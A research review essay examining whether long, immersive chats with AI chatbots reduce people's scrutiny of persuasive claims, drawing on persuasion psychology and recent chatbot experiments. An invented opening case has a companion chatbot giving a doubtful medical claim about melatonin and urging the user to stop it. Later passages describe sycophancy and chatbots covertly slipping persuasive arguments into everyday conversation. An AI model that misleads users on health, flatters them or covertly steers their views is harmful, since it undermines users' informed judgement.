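# Whether long, immersive conversations with AI systems weaken resistance to persuasion

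## What resisting persuasion means, and how long conversations could affect it

Resistance to persuasion is whatever a person does or thinks that reduces a message's effect on their attitude, such as arguing back, doubting the speaker or leaving. Psychologists learned most of what they know about it from speeches, advertisements and short printed texts. A conversation with an AI chatbot, by contrast, can last for hours and resume the next day with a stored record of the last one, and the chatbot can give a new answer to every objection. Some researchers fear that people examine claims less closely as such a conversation goes on, or as they form something like a relationship with the chatbot.

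An invented case illustrates the worry. At nine in the evening, a woman opens a companion chatbot, one designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. She talks about her shift, her sister and how badly she has been sleeping. At eleven she mentions that she takes melatonin. The chatbot replies that nightly melatonin permanently shuts down the body's own supply and that she should stop tonight. The claim is doubtful, and at nine she might have asked where it came from. Is she less likely to ask at eleven, and if so, is the two-hour conversation the reason?

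How many people are ever in her position depends on what counts as a companion. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and found that 20.2% had at some time used a companion platform such as Replika or Character.AI. Of those, 31.1% had tried one only once or twice, and 7.6%, or about 1.5% of the sample, used one daily. Even that 1.5% may be too high for the British public, since 92.7% of the sample had used some chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study of the public. For the United States, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, puts the figure at 27% of adult internet users, but this includes people who turn to a chatbot for personal advice or just for amusement. Of that group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI, and 35% said their chatbot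 sometimes agreed with them too much. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

A two-hour session is unusual. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) reports a worldwide average of 3.5 minutes on companion platforms. Some conversations run much longer, though. In the donated chats analyzed in *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), the median Replika transcript had 30 turns, but a few enormous ones raised the mean to 564. A transcript can span many sittings, so these are not session lengths. Any effects that occur deep into a conversation reach only a minority of users, though those users account for a large share of all the talk.

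### Persuasion, scrutiny and the forms of resistance

Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes, feels or does through communication, while leaving them free to refuse. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but many accounts describe it as influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for instance by exploiting loneliness or hiding the attempt. A chatbot persuades overtly when it openly argues for a position, and covertly when it slips arguments into talk about something else. Hiding an argument does not by itself make it manipulative, since the argument may be sound, and open appeals can also manipulate.

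Scrutiny means thinking about whether a claim is true and whether the reasons for it are good. It can end in agreement. If the woman looks up the melatonin claim and finds solid trials supporting it, she will change her mind even though her scrutiny has not weakened. Resistance does not require scrutiny, since she might reject the claim without thinking about it because she dislikes advice.

Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, classify the ways people resist persuasion, and a chatbot user could use any of them. She can contest the content by counterarguing, which means producing reasons against the claim, silently or aloud. Forewarning encourages counterarguing by telling people in advance that someone will try to persuade them, or what that person will try to persuade them of. Inoculation prepares people to counterargue by exposing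 them to a weakened argument or tactic together with its refutation. She can also contest the source, on the ground that chatbots make up medical facts, or contest the tactic, if she notices that the chatbot tends to bring up alarming news when she says good night. Noticing this draws on her persuasion knowledge, meaning her beliefs about who is trying to influence her, why and how.

She can also bolster her own view without disputing the claim, by recalling that melatonin has worked well for her for a year. She can avoid the message by changing the subject or closing the app. Fransen and colleagues add biased processing, such as deciding that the risk is real but applies to other people.

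These ways of resisting persuasion take different amounts of effort. Fransen and colleagues describe research that treats dismissing the source as a low-effort alternative to counterarguing, since it requires only one fact about the speaker. Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer (2023), in *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, class both counterarguing and bolstering as effortful. If a long conversation weakens resistance, then, one would expect counterarguing to weaken before distrust of the source does. An experimenter who measured only distrust could miss the change.

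Resisting a message can also affect how certain people are of their attitudes, even when the attitudes themselves show no difference. Blankenship and colleagues gave 241 students who favoured drug testing for welfare recipients a message against it. All read the same text, but half expected the strongest arguments on that side and half expected the weakest. The students then wrote down their thoughts, and a computer told them, regardless of what they had written, either that they had refuted the message or that they had supported their own opinion. Students who believed they had refuted strong arguments were more certain afterwards than students who believed they had refuted weak ones, by 7.0 to 6.1 on a nine-point scale. Among those who believed they had supported their own opinion, the expected strength of the arguments made no difference to certainty. It also had no reliable effect on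 the attitudes themselves, so a before-and-after opinion score would not have detected the difference in certainty.

### When people weigh arguments

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, is the best-known account of when people scrutinise a message. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments that bear on an issue. People do more of it when they are able to, which takes time, some knowledge and freedom from distraction, and when they are motivated to, usually because they have a stake in the answer. When people have both the ability and the motivation, their attitudes depend mostly on the quality of the arguments. When they lack either, they rely more on cues that take little thought, such as whether they like the speaker, whether the speaker seems expert, and how smoothly the words read, which psychologists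 call fluency. These two ways of judging a message are ends of a scale, and most judgements fall between them.

In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students that their university might make seniors pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some students heard that the rule could start the next year, others that it was ten years off. Each heard either strong or weak arguments for the exam, from either an expert commission or a high-school class. Students who might have to take the exam were swayed mostly by the quality of the arguments, while those it would never affect were swayed mostly by the source. Researchers have since used the comparison between strong and weak arguments to measure how carefully people scrutinize a message. In this argument-strength test, a smaller gap between the effects of strong and weak arguments means that people are weighing the arguments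 less.

The woman's liking for the chatbot and its fluent prose can both act as cues. Tiredness may also have reduced her ability to weigh a medical claim. But the claim concerns her own body and a pill she takes, and a personal stake is one of the things that makes people think harder. So the model alone does not predict how she will respond at eleven o'clock. Critics have a more general complaint, that the model can fit almost any result after the fact. It allows liking to act as a cue, to make a person listen more closely, or to colour how she reads each argument.

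### Four things that "long and immersive" can mean

Discussions of long, immersive chats tend to conflate four things that can vary separately. The simplest is session length, which can be measured in minutes or in turns. The two measures can differ widely, since someone asking for help with a spreadsheet may take a dozen turns over two hours, while a chatty user may take hundreds in the same time.

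Absorption is a state in which a story or conversation takes up so much of a person's attention that they notice less of everything else. Researchers who study stories call it "transportation". It may peak ten minutes into a role-play and end within an hour.

Mental fatigue is the reduced ability or willingness to make an effort after long, demanding activity. The woman may already have been fatigued from work, in which case the chat did not cause it. Cognitive load is the demand that a competing task places on attention and working memory, leaving less of both for judging a message. It ends when that task stops, whereas fatigue lasts until the person rests.

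A relationship with a chatbot can also build up over weeks or months, possibly through sessions of only three minutes. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People for whom the chatbots were a larger part of daily life at the first survey used them more for companionship a year later and told them more about themselves. How long someone had used chatbots before the first survey barely predicted how intensively they used them later or how much they disclosed, which suggests that length of use is a poor measure of closeness. The study lost 63% of its first sample and did not measure persuasion, so its results bear on how such relationships develop but don't show whether they make anyone easier to convince.

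The distinctions have practical consequences. A reminder to take a break might relieve fatigue and do nothing at all about a friendship.

### Measuring a change of mind

Experimenters mostly report attitude change in percentage points or standard deviations. Percentage points measure changes in the share of people who hold a view, so if support for a policy rises from 40% to 45%, the change is five percentage points. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, so an effect in standard deviations compares the shift with the ordinary differences between people.

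Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, give both units for the same experiment. They asked participants about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. One overt conversation, in which a chatbot argued against the participant's view, moved answers by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or 0.36 standard deviations. It also shifted the result of a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert arguments, which a chatbot worked into everyday use, moved answers by 0.034 standard deviations and the vote by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero.

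Standard deviations do not convert at a fixed rate into the percentage of people who change sides. If opinion followed a bell curve and the public split evenly, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations would move about 14% of people across the middle. Velez and colleagues found 21%, partly because they measured the vote with one survey question and the shift in standard deviations with three. The percentage who cross also depends on how many people started near the middle.

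### Receiving a message and accepting it

A message can change only the minds it reaches. The political scientist John Zaller built this into a model of public opinion in 1992, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply it to chatbots. In its simplest form:

effect = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

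For example, Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. In a separate survey experiment, where taking part required talking with a chatbot, the conversation raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 a month later. Multiplying 0.9% by 5 points gives a lasting effect of roughly 0.04 points across everyone who saw the advertisement, or about four people in 10,000. This may be an overestimate, because it assumes that people who answer an advertisement are as easy to persuade as paid survey participants, and Chen and colleagues found the survey participants more willing to engage. Even regular users of a chatbot may not receive the persuasive message. In the covert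 part of the experiment by Velez and colleagues, only 60% of participants ever had a conversation that touched on basic income, and reaching that share required changes to the platform.

The worry is that long conversations make people more likely to accept each argument, but they also expose people to more arguments. Suppose each argument has a 5% chance of changing a person's mind, however late in the conversation it comes. The chance that she has changed her mind is 19% after four arguments and 56% after sixteen, even though her resistance stays the same. If she instead grows warier, so that each argument in the longer conversation has only a 3% chance, the total after sixteen is still 39%, about twice that of the shorter conversation. Greater persuasion in longer conversations is therefore weak evidence that resistance has fallen. A higher rate of acceptance per argument, or less counterarguing,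 would be better evidence.

An experimenter could also make the opposite mistake of treating an unchanged opinion as evidence that the person resisted. Receiving an argument includes following it, and a tired or distracted person follows less. By eleven, the woman could have stopped scrutinising altogether and still keep her old opinion, because she never took in the chatbot's reasons. Fransen and colleagues distinguish motivated resistance, which is a person's effort to hold on to an attitude, from outcome resistance, which is the absence of change, whatever the cause.

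## The view that load, absorption and fatigue reduce scrutiny

Judging a claim takes attention and effort. On one view, hours of conversation with a chatbot leave a person with less of both, so they still follow what it writes but raise fewer objections. Cognitive load, absorption and fatigue could each have this effect. Repetition could too, because a claim someone has seen before tends to feel truer even when no one has given a reason for it. The evidence comes mostly from experiments on speeches, printed stories and lists of statements.

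The view predicts that reduced scrutiny makes weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less persuasive. If the woman with the melatonin scrutinises less at eleven than she did at nine, a chatbot's weak reasons for stopping the pill should convince her more than they would have earlier, because she misses their flaws, while strong reasons should convince her less, because she also misses their merits.

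### Distraction and cognitive load

Research on distraction began in 1964, when the psychologists Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby showed some students a film of a professor giving a speech against college fraternities. Others heard the same speech while watching *Day of the Painter*, an amusing short film on an unrelated subject. Fraternity members who watched the comedy came away more critical of fraternities than members who watched the professor. *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (Stiff and Mongeau, 2016) recounts the explanation that people who disagree with a speaker normally argue back in their heads, and that the comedy kept the students from doing so.

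The comedy may also just have put the students in a good mood. Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock tested that possibility in 1976, in the experiment that most directly supports the view. They varied the arguments as well as the distraction. Students listened to a message about tuition at their university while noting where on a screen an X flashed, and the flashes came faster for some groups than for others. More frequent flashes made students agree more with weak arguments and less with strong ones. A good mood should have raised agreement in both cases. Interrupted thinking should produce the pattern they found, because distracted students would miss flaws in the weak arguments and merits in the strong ones.

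Later evidence complicates the idea that distraction aids persuasion by suppressing counterarguments. In 1986 Buller pooled 38 studies and found that distractions unrelated to the speaker generally reduced persuasion, mainly because people understood less of the message. There was little support for the counterargument explanation, although Buller thought poor measures of counterarguing might have prevented a fair test. Stiff and Mongeau add that a distraction has to be substantial before it reduces comprehension enough to matter.

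The average drop in persuasion that Buller found across 38 studies rules out the simple idea that distracted people will believe anything. It is less of a problem for the account that Petty and his colleagues tested, which also predicts a drop if most of the studies used reasonably good arguments. Only a comparison of strong with weak arguments can show whether scrutiny fell. Most experimenters did not make that comparison, which leaves the question open in much of this literature.

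One informative failure comes from Tetlock (1976), *The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change*, which attacked "cultural truisms", beliefs so widely shared that people have seldom had to defend them. Neither an easy nor a demanding distraction affected comprehension, belief, attitudes or the thoughts people reported. Tetlock suggested that this still fits the counterarguing explanation, since people with no counterarguments ready have none for a distraction to disrupt. With only 100 participants across two experiments, he could easily have missed a modest effect. But by his reasoning, if the woman has never heard anyone dispute melatonin, she may have little to say against the chatbot at any hour.

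#### Believing statements marked as false

Daniel Gilbert proposed a more radical version of the load argument, in which people believe a statement in the act of understanding it. In his account, rejecting the statement is a second step that takes effort, and a busy person may never complete it. In a 1990 experiment by Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone, participants read statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "a tica is a fox", each followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded and they had to respond to it at once. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) report in *Believe It or Not* that the interruption did not impair memory for true statements, which participants identified correctly 58% of the time with the tone and 55% without it. For false statements, accuracy fell from 55% without the tone to 35% with it.

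Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, tested the idea in a mock sentencing task. Participants read two crime reports scrolling across a screen, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other more excusable. While reading, half of the participants also had to watch a stream of digits for the number 5. Everyone then recommended prison terms of up to 20 years. According to figures in the essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, participants with the digit task gave an average of 11.15 years to the criminal whose report contained aggravating falsehoods and 5.83 years to the one whose report contained excuses. Without the task, the averages were 7.03 and 6.03 years. The gap between the two sentences was therefore more than five years among participants with the digit task and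 one year among the rest.

Two later challenges limit what can be concluded from this. Hasson and colleagues noticed that people learned almost nothing from being told that one of Gilbert's statements was false. Learning that a tica is not a fox, for example, leaves open what a tica is. The researchers showed 20 students photographs of faces, each with a statement labelled true or false of that person. Some statements were informative when false, such as that the person owns a television, since someone who does not is unusual and easy to picture. Others were uninformative when false, such as that the person walks barefoot to work, since hardly anyone does. An interruption made students misremember false statements as true only when the falsity was uninformative. The claim that melatonin shuts down the body's own supply is probably informative when false, because the woman can then keep taking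 her pill.

The other challenge is that a study failed to reproduce the courtroom result. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, played crime reports to 74 students in Brussels. One speaker read the true statements and another read the false ones, and half of the students had to count every form of the French verb *avoir*. The false statements swayed both groups' judgements about equally, by 0.48 standard deviations among students who were counting and 0.57 among the rest. A second experiment was closer to the original, using coloured text that crawled across a screen and a search for the digit 5. The false statements swayed judgements by 1.35 standard deviations with the search and 1.00 without it, but the difference was too unreliable to count as an effect of load.

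The second experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. It had only 43 participants, and those with the digit task responded correctly on about 18% of trials, so it is unclear how hard they were trying to do both tasks. But the result that matters most for chatbots does not depend on comparing the two groups. Even undistracted students let statements they knew to be false affect their judgements, and in the first experiment they also misremembered more false statements as true than true ones as false. If people are this credulous when they are paying full attention, the woman may be nearly as vulnerable at nine as at eleven, and the length of the conversation matters less.

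All of these experiments also differ from ordinary conversation. Gilbert's participants knew which statements were false because those statements were marked in red, and load made them lose track. A chatbot's errors are unmarked, so a user has to suspect that a claim is false in the first place. Experiments on remembering a label provide little evidence about how load affects that suspicion.

### Absorption in stories

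People who are absorbed in a novel seldom stop to dispute it. In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock introduced a questionnaire that measures absorption by how vividly readers pictured a story's events, how much the story moved them and whether their attention wandered. In their best-known story, a psychiatric patient on a day pass kills a little girl at a shopping mall. After reading it, people who reported more absorption held beliefs closer to those the story implied, for example about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have.

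Green and Brock tested scrutiny directly in one of their four experiments. They asked 69 readers to mark any passage that rang false, and the more absorbed readers marked fewer. The cause could run from scrutiny to absorption, since a reader who keeps noticing false notes will have trouble getting absorbed. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference to how absorbed people were or what they believed afterwards. The fourth experiment, with 258 participants, used reading instructions to lower absorption, and beliefs moved less toward the story as a result. This was important because the readers who became absorbed in the other experiments may simply have been those who already found the story believable.

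On average, stories change people's attitudes. In 2016, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled experiments that compared people who had received a story with people who had not. They found a correlation of .19 between receiving the story and holding the attitude it favoured, equivalent to about 0.39 standard deviations. This does not show that stories work by reducing counterarguing, since a story can also persuade by supplying a vivid example or a new fact. In 2020, Chelsea Ratcliff and Ye Sun pooled studies that measured resistance itself. Stories met with less resistance than other kinds of message, and more engaged readers resisted less, but both effects were small.

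Publication bias could account for some of this effect. Journals have tended to prefer positive findings, so small studies in which a story failed to lower resistance are more likely to have gone unpublished, and a meta-analysis can include only the studies that can be found. Because the effect is already small, even a modest correction for this bias could eliminate it.

Why people argue less with stories is also uncertain. Fransen and colleagues suggest that people counterargue less because they do not realise that a story is meant to persuade them, and that they may start again when something in it reveals this purpose. On this explanation absorption does not reduce resistance, so people would leave even a dull anecdote unchallenged if its purpose were well hidden, and would argue with a gripping one if its purpose were obvious. The woman should therefore take a break if the problem is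 absorption, but if it is hidden intent, she needs to know what the chatbot is for.

In their fourth experiment, Pantazi and colleagues found that people were more inclined to treat false statements as true when the statements were part of a connected account than when they were separate items in a list. This evidence concerns the form of a message more than the reader's state of mind. A narrative is hard to check piece by piece. Much of what a chatbot writes is also connected prose, whether or not the reader finds it absorbing.

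#### A test with a storytelling chatbot

For a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) recruited Americans online and asked them whether buying and selling kidneys should be legal. Of the 632 participants in the analysis, a control group wrote a short paragraph about their own opinion. The rest talked for about four minutes with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which argued for legal kidney markets. They could reply three times. Depending on the group, the chatbot appealed to overall benefits, appealed to rights and duties, appealed to emotion, or told a story.

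In the transcripts that Sheen gives as typical, the story version handles an objection differently from the benefits version. When a user objects that the poor would be exploited and black markets would arise, the reply in the benefits version is that regulation can ensure fair compensation and protect the vulnerable, a claim one can dispute. The story version only implies an answer, by continuing its tale of Leila, a young woman with kidney failure in a mountain village, whom a shady dealer now approaches because legal sales are banned.

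Right after the conversation, every group that had talked with the chatbot had moved toward legal markets by roughly half a point on a nine-point scale, and no style of argument was reliably more persuasive than the others. Seven weeks later, with 449 people still taking part, only the story group differed significantly from its starting position. Taken alone, the later result looks like good evidence that absorption produces lasting persuasion.

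The numbers do not support that reading. At seven weeks the story group had moved 0.22 standard deviations from its starting point (p = .045) and the benefits group 0.19 (p = .08). Only the first shift is significant at the usual .05 threshold, but the two are almost the same size, and a test comparing change across all the groups found no significant difference (p = .77). When Sheen combined the four chatbot groups and compared them with the people who had only written a paragraph, the difference at seven weeks was 0.14 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. At eighteen weeks the story group no longer differed significantly from its own baseline, though the combined chatbot groups did.

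Sheen's explanation is nearly the opposite of the view that conversation reduces scrutiny. Sheen proposes that talking with a chatbot makes people think harder, because they have to put their position into words and respond to arguments, and that attitudes formed this way last longer. The study did not measure how hard people thought, so it doesn't establish either view. A second experiment, with 867 people and the newer GPT-4o, offers slight evidence against Sheen's explanation. A week later, people who said they remembered the conversation vividly had changed their minds slightly more (a correlation of .12), while how accurately they remembered its arguments made no difference. If people had changed their minds by weighing the arguments carefully, one might expect accurate memory to matter. But the correlation accounts for less than 2% of the variation in attitude change, and people may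 have found the conversation more memorable because it persuaded them.

### Fatigue and self-control

The case for fatigue rests largely on the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use and recovers with rest. Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann (2007), in *Resistance to persuasion as self-regulation*, argued that counterarguing uses the same supply, because people have to recall contrary information and apply it while still taking in the message. They found that people who had just exerted self-control on another task resisted a message less, particularly when its arguments were specious.

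Four studies by Melissa Burkley from 2008 link resistance to persuasion with self-control. According to the abstract, which the blog post *Is offering candy to dieters a great way to sell them a car?* (2011) reprints, people who had resisted a message did worse at a later task that required self-control. Two further studies found that people whose self-control was already depleted were easier to persuade. Together, these findings suggest that each objection a person raises makes the next one harder. A human opponent would also tire, but a chatbot can produce its twentieth rebuttal as readily as its first, so on this account a person would lose a long argument with it by being worn down, whoever was right.

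The two sets of studies differ, though, on which arguments benefit more. Wheeler and his colleagues found the larger effect with specious arguments, as reduced scrutiny predicts. Burkley's fourth study found it with strong arguments, and the rationale was that strong arguments take more effort to resist. Each result makes sense by itself, but a theory that can explain both has not passed the argument-strength test, because no outcome would have counted against it.

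The evidence for ego depletion then weakened. In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues had pooled the published experiments and found a substantial average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. In 2016, Hagger led an attempt to reproduce the effect in 23 laboratories, with 2,141 participants and an analysis plan fixed in advance, and found an effect of 0.04. Kathleen Vohs, who had published well-known evidence for depletion, led another attempt in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants, published in 2021, which found an effect of 0.06. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. When Vohs and her colleagues included the participants their rules had excluded, the effect became statistically significant but was still only 0.08.

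These replications did not measure persuasion. Participants did one task meant to use up self-control and then another meant to reveal the loss, so counterarguing may still be more fragile than the abilities tested. But the persuasion studies assumed depletion, came from the same period as the original depletion studies, and had far smaller samples than the replications. Without an independent replication that measures attitudes, they deserve little weight. The drop from 0.62 to 0.04 also shows how badly a published literature can exaggerate an effect, which is a reason for caution about the studies of stories as well.

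Even if depletion changes what people agree with, it may not change their behaviour. *When attitudes and habits don't correspond* reports three studies, with 98, 104 and 137 participants, in which depleted people agreed more with a persuasive message but were no more likely to change their behaviour. If that holds, the woman might agree that the pill is bad for her and still take it half an hour later. However, the studies used the same kind of manipulation that failed in the large replications, so their finding of greater agreement is as doubtful as the other findings.

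Tiredness could still reduce scrutiny, because the depletion experiments used tasks that last minutes, and a person who has worked all day and stayed up late is in a different condition. Antonius Wiehler and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who spent a working day on hard mental tasks shifted toward rewards that came sooner and took less effort, compared with people who had spent the day on easy ones. If tired people avoid effort in general, they may also avoid the effort of checking a claim. That inference is plausible, but the experiment tested choices about money and exertion, not persuasion. On a competing account of depletion, tired people do not run out of any mental resource but become less willing to try. If so, they could still scrutinise a claim that matters enough to them, as one about their own health might.

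### Repetition

The evidence for repetition is firmer. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to judge 60 plausible statements on each of three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared every time and the rest were new. The students' confidence rose only for the repeated statements. Many laboratories have since reproduced the finding, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. It can occur even when people know the correct answer, and warnings do not reliably remove it.

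Fluency is the usual explanation for why repetition makes a claim more believable. A sentence is easier to process the second time, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. This is a fairly reasonable rule in everyday life, since people probably hear true statements more often than any particular false one. But repetition makes a sentence easier to process whatever its source, so a chatbot that makes the same claim twice can have some of the effect that two independent sources should have.

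Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber measured in 2021 how the effect grows, repeating trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. Ratings of truth kept rising, but by less and less. The second encounter added the most, and the curve was roughly logarithmic:

rated truth after n encounters = rating after one encounter + b × log₂(n)

Here b is the amount that each doubling of the number of encounters adds. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.2 points on a six-point scale. Hearing a claim twice then adds 0.2 points, hearing it four times adds 0.4, and hearing it sixteen times adds 0.8. The sixteenth encounter alone adds only about 0.02. If a chatbot's claims about melatonin follow this curve, most of the effect of repetition comes early, and a conversation would have to double in length, with the claim recurring at the same rate, for repetition to add another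 0.2.

Repetition is connected to scrutiny, though less simply than distraction is. Nadia Brashier, Emmaline Eliseev and Elizabeth Marsh found in 2020 that repetition stopped making statements seem truer when people rated each statement's accuracy on first meeting it, if they knew enough to judge it. So checking a claim the first time gives some protection against later repetitions. The woman who asks at nine where the melatonin claim comes from may be less swayed when she hears it again at eleven than one who lets it pass. But most people know little about how the body regulates melatonin, so she may lack the knowledge this protection requires.

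The trivia experiments may also be a poor guide to repeated arguments. In 1979 John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played students a persuasive message one, three or five times. Agreement was higher after three hearings than after one, then fell after five. Counterarguing first declined, then increased. Repeated pressure to change their minds can annoy people in a way that a bare fact about rivers or capitals does not, so a chatbot that returned to melatonin every ten minutes might well provoke more resistance than it wore down.

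### From the laboratory to a two-hour chat

A long chat contains something like each of these conditions, but the likeness is closer for some than for others.

Findings about distraction are the hardest to apply to conversations with chatbots, at least written ones. Festinger and Maccoby's students could not pause the professor's speech, and Gilbert's crime reports moved across the screen at a speed the experimenter chose. A chatbot's written reply stays on the screen, so the user can reread it, look up a phrase from it, or come back to it later. Stiff and Mongeau describe an experiment by Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly in which a difficult message was best understood, and most persuasive, in writing, as one would expect if people reread the hard parts. Experimenters have also found that giving distracted people more time to think about a message restores the influence of argument quality.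 Spoken conversations with a chatbot offer much less of this protection, because speech continues unless the listener interrupts.

A chat can occupy the user with something else while it presents a claim. If the woman is composing a message about a quarrel with her sister and the chatbot's reply mentions melatonin in its last line, the quarrel partly distracts her from the claim, as the comedy did in Festinger and Maccoby's experiment. Many people also chat while watching television or answering other messages. In a 2012 study by Se-Hoon Jeong and Yoori Hwang, which Stiff and Mongeau cite, such multitasking reduced both comprehension and counterarguing. Because these effects could offset each other, the net effect on persuasion is uncertain.

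Short interruptions could make a message more persuasive. In five studies from 2015 that Stiff and Mongeau describe, Daniella Kupor and Zakary Tormala briefly interrupted persuasive messages, once with a pause that looked like a video loading. People responded more favourably to the interrupted messages. Kupor and Tormala thought the pause made people curious about what came next, although Stiff and Mongeau point out that it could also have interfered with counterarguing. A chatbot that takes a few seconds to produce each answer creates similar pauses throughout a long conversation. Whether they have the same effect when the user expects them is unknown.

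A chatbot's manner can also distract. Buller treated distractions that come from the speaker separately because they shift attention from the message to the speaker. Stiff and Mongeau report that Buller found these distractions slightly increased persuasion when the speaker was credible (an average correlation of .15) and slightly reduced it when the speaker was not (−.10). A companion's distinctive voice and warm persona might therefore make it more persuasive to a user who trusts it and less persuasive to one who thinks chatbots make things up.

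How well the comparison with stories holds depends heavily on what the user is doing. Someone in a three-hour fantasy role-play has characters, a plot and suspense, and the research on absorption plausibly applies to what the characters tell her. Someone asking for help with a tax return has none of these. The woman's conversation falls in between. Her day gives the evening a thread, but the melatonin claim is about the real world and does not advance any plot. Users also write half of the text, which could deepen absorption because the story is partly theirs. But they have to reply at every turn, which gives them a chance to object that readers of a printed story don't have. Green and Brock's readers had to be asked to mark false notes, whereas a chatbot user can type "are you sure?" at any point and the conversation will turn to the answer.

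Hidden intent, the other explanation for why stories meet less resistance, may apply to conversations with AI better than absorption does. People open a companion app to talk, and they have no particular reason to expect an argument. This would make them less guarded from the start, so hidden intent gives no reason to expect resistance to fall as the conversation continues. Resistance might even rise if the user begins to notice what the chatbot keeps coming back to.

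Repetition needs the fewest assumptions, because it works on alert people and requires neither a plot nor a demanding task. Chatbots often restate earlier points when they summarise or give advice, and those that store memories of past conversations can repeat a claim days later. How often a typical chatbot repeats the same factual claim to the same person would have to be measured, but the answer matters less because the effect grows logarithmically, and two or three repetitions already produce much of it.

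Fatigue is the least convincing of the three explanations. The depletion experiments used deliberately unpleasant tasks, such as suppressing a habit or following an awkward rule, and most companion chat involves nothing similar. A long dispute with a chatbot might be comparable, if Burkley was right that resisting persuasion is itself tiring, but most people don't spend their evenings that way. Participants in an experiment usually feel obliged to finish, whereas chatbot users who find a conversation tiring tend to leave, so those still talking in the second hour are partly the people it doesn't tire. And if the woman's exhaustion at eleven comes from her shift, she would be just as tired if she had been chatting for only five minutes.

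## The view that chatbots persuade through information, not weakened scrutiny

Suppose the woman stops taking melatonin at eleven because the chatbot has made a dozen claims about hormones, doses and sleep trials, most of them new to her. She read them, saw that they were relevant to her pill and found nothing wrong with them. On the rival view, this is roughly what happens whenever someone changes their mind in a chat. They receive many relevant claims and pay attention to them, and the conversation does not have to wear down their resistance. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* presents this favourably, arguing that dialogue conveys persuasive information better than broadcasting does and that language models can supply dialogue on a large scale.

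If chatbots persuade through information, a chatbot should persuade more when it supplies more relevant claims, and its warmth should matter less. A page of text with the same arguments should also be about as persuasive as a chat.

### More claims, more persuasion

The largest test comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They paid 76,977 British adults to discuss politics with one of 19 language models, on 707 issues in all. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model that was trying to persuade them of it, and then rated it again. Conversations ran from two to ten turns. Anyone could leave after two and still collect the full fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

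For comparison, some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points, or 41%, further than reading its message. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. Smaller experiments by Argyle (2025) had not found this advantage. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

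Conversation could have been more persuasive because it is engaging, or just because seven turns hold more material than 200 words. To find out what made a chatbot persuasive, the researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies that rely more on sympathy, appealing to the person's own moral values and drawing out their views at length before arguing, did worse than that plain instruction. Tailoring the arguments to information about the person added only 0.4 points. These results count against the idea that chatbots persuade mainly through rapport, although nine minutes is little time to build any.

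Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion, and the correlation between density and persuasion was .76. Density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all the chatbot versions they tested, and 75% among models that companies such as OpenAI had trained for release.

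Those percentages describe differences between chatbots, so they do not show that facts caused 44% of any person's change of mind. The correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from .05 to .99, because it rests on only eight strategies. A model that cites evidence also differs from one that tells stories in more than its number of facts. For example, it may sound more expert.

The density of factual claims also leaves much of the persuasion unexplained. The average version of the chatbot moved opinions 9.4 points while making 5.6 checkable claims. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for only 1.7 points. This estimate is crude because the first few claims may persuade more than later ones, and a chatbot can give a good reason that contains no checkable fact. Still, the number of claims explains differences in persuasiveness between chatbots better than it explains why they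 persuade at all.

### Slowing the AI to human speed

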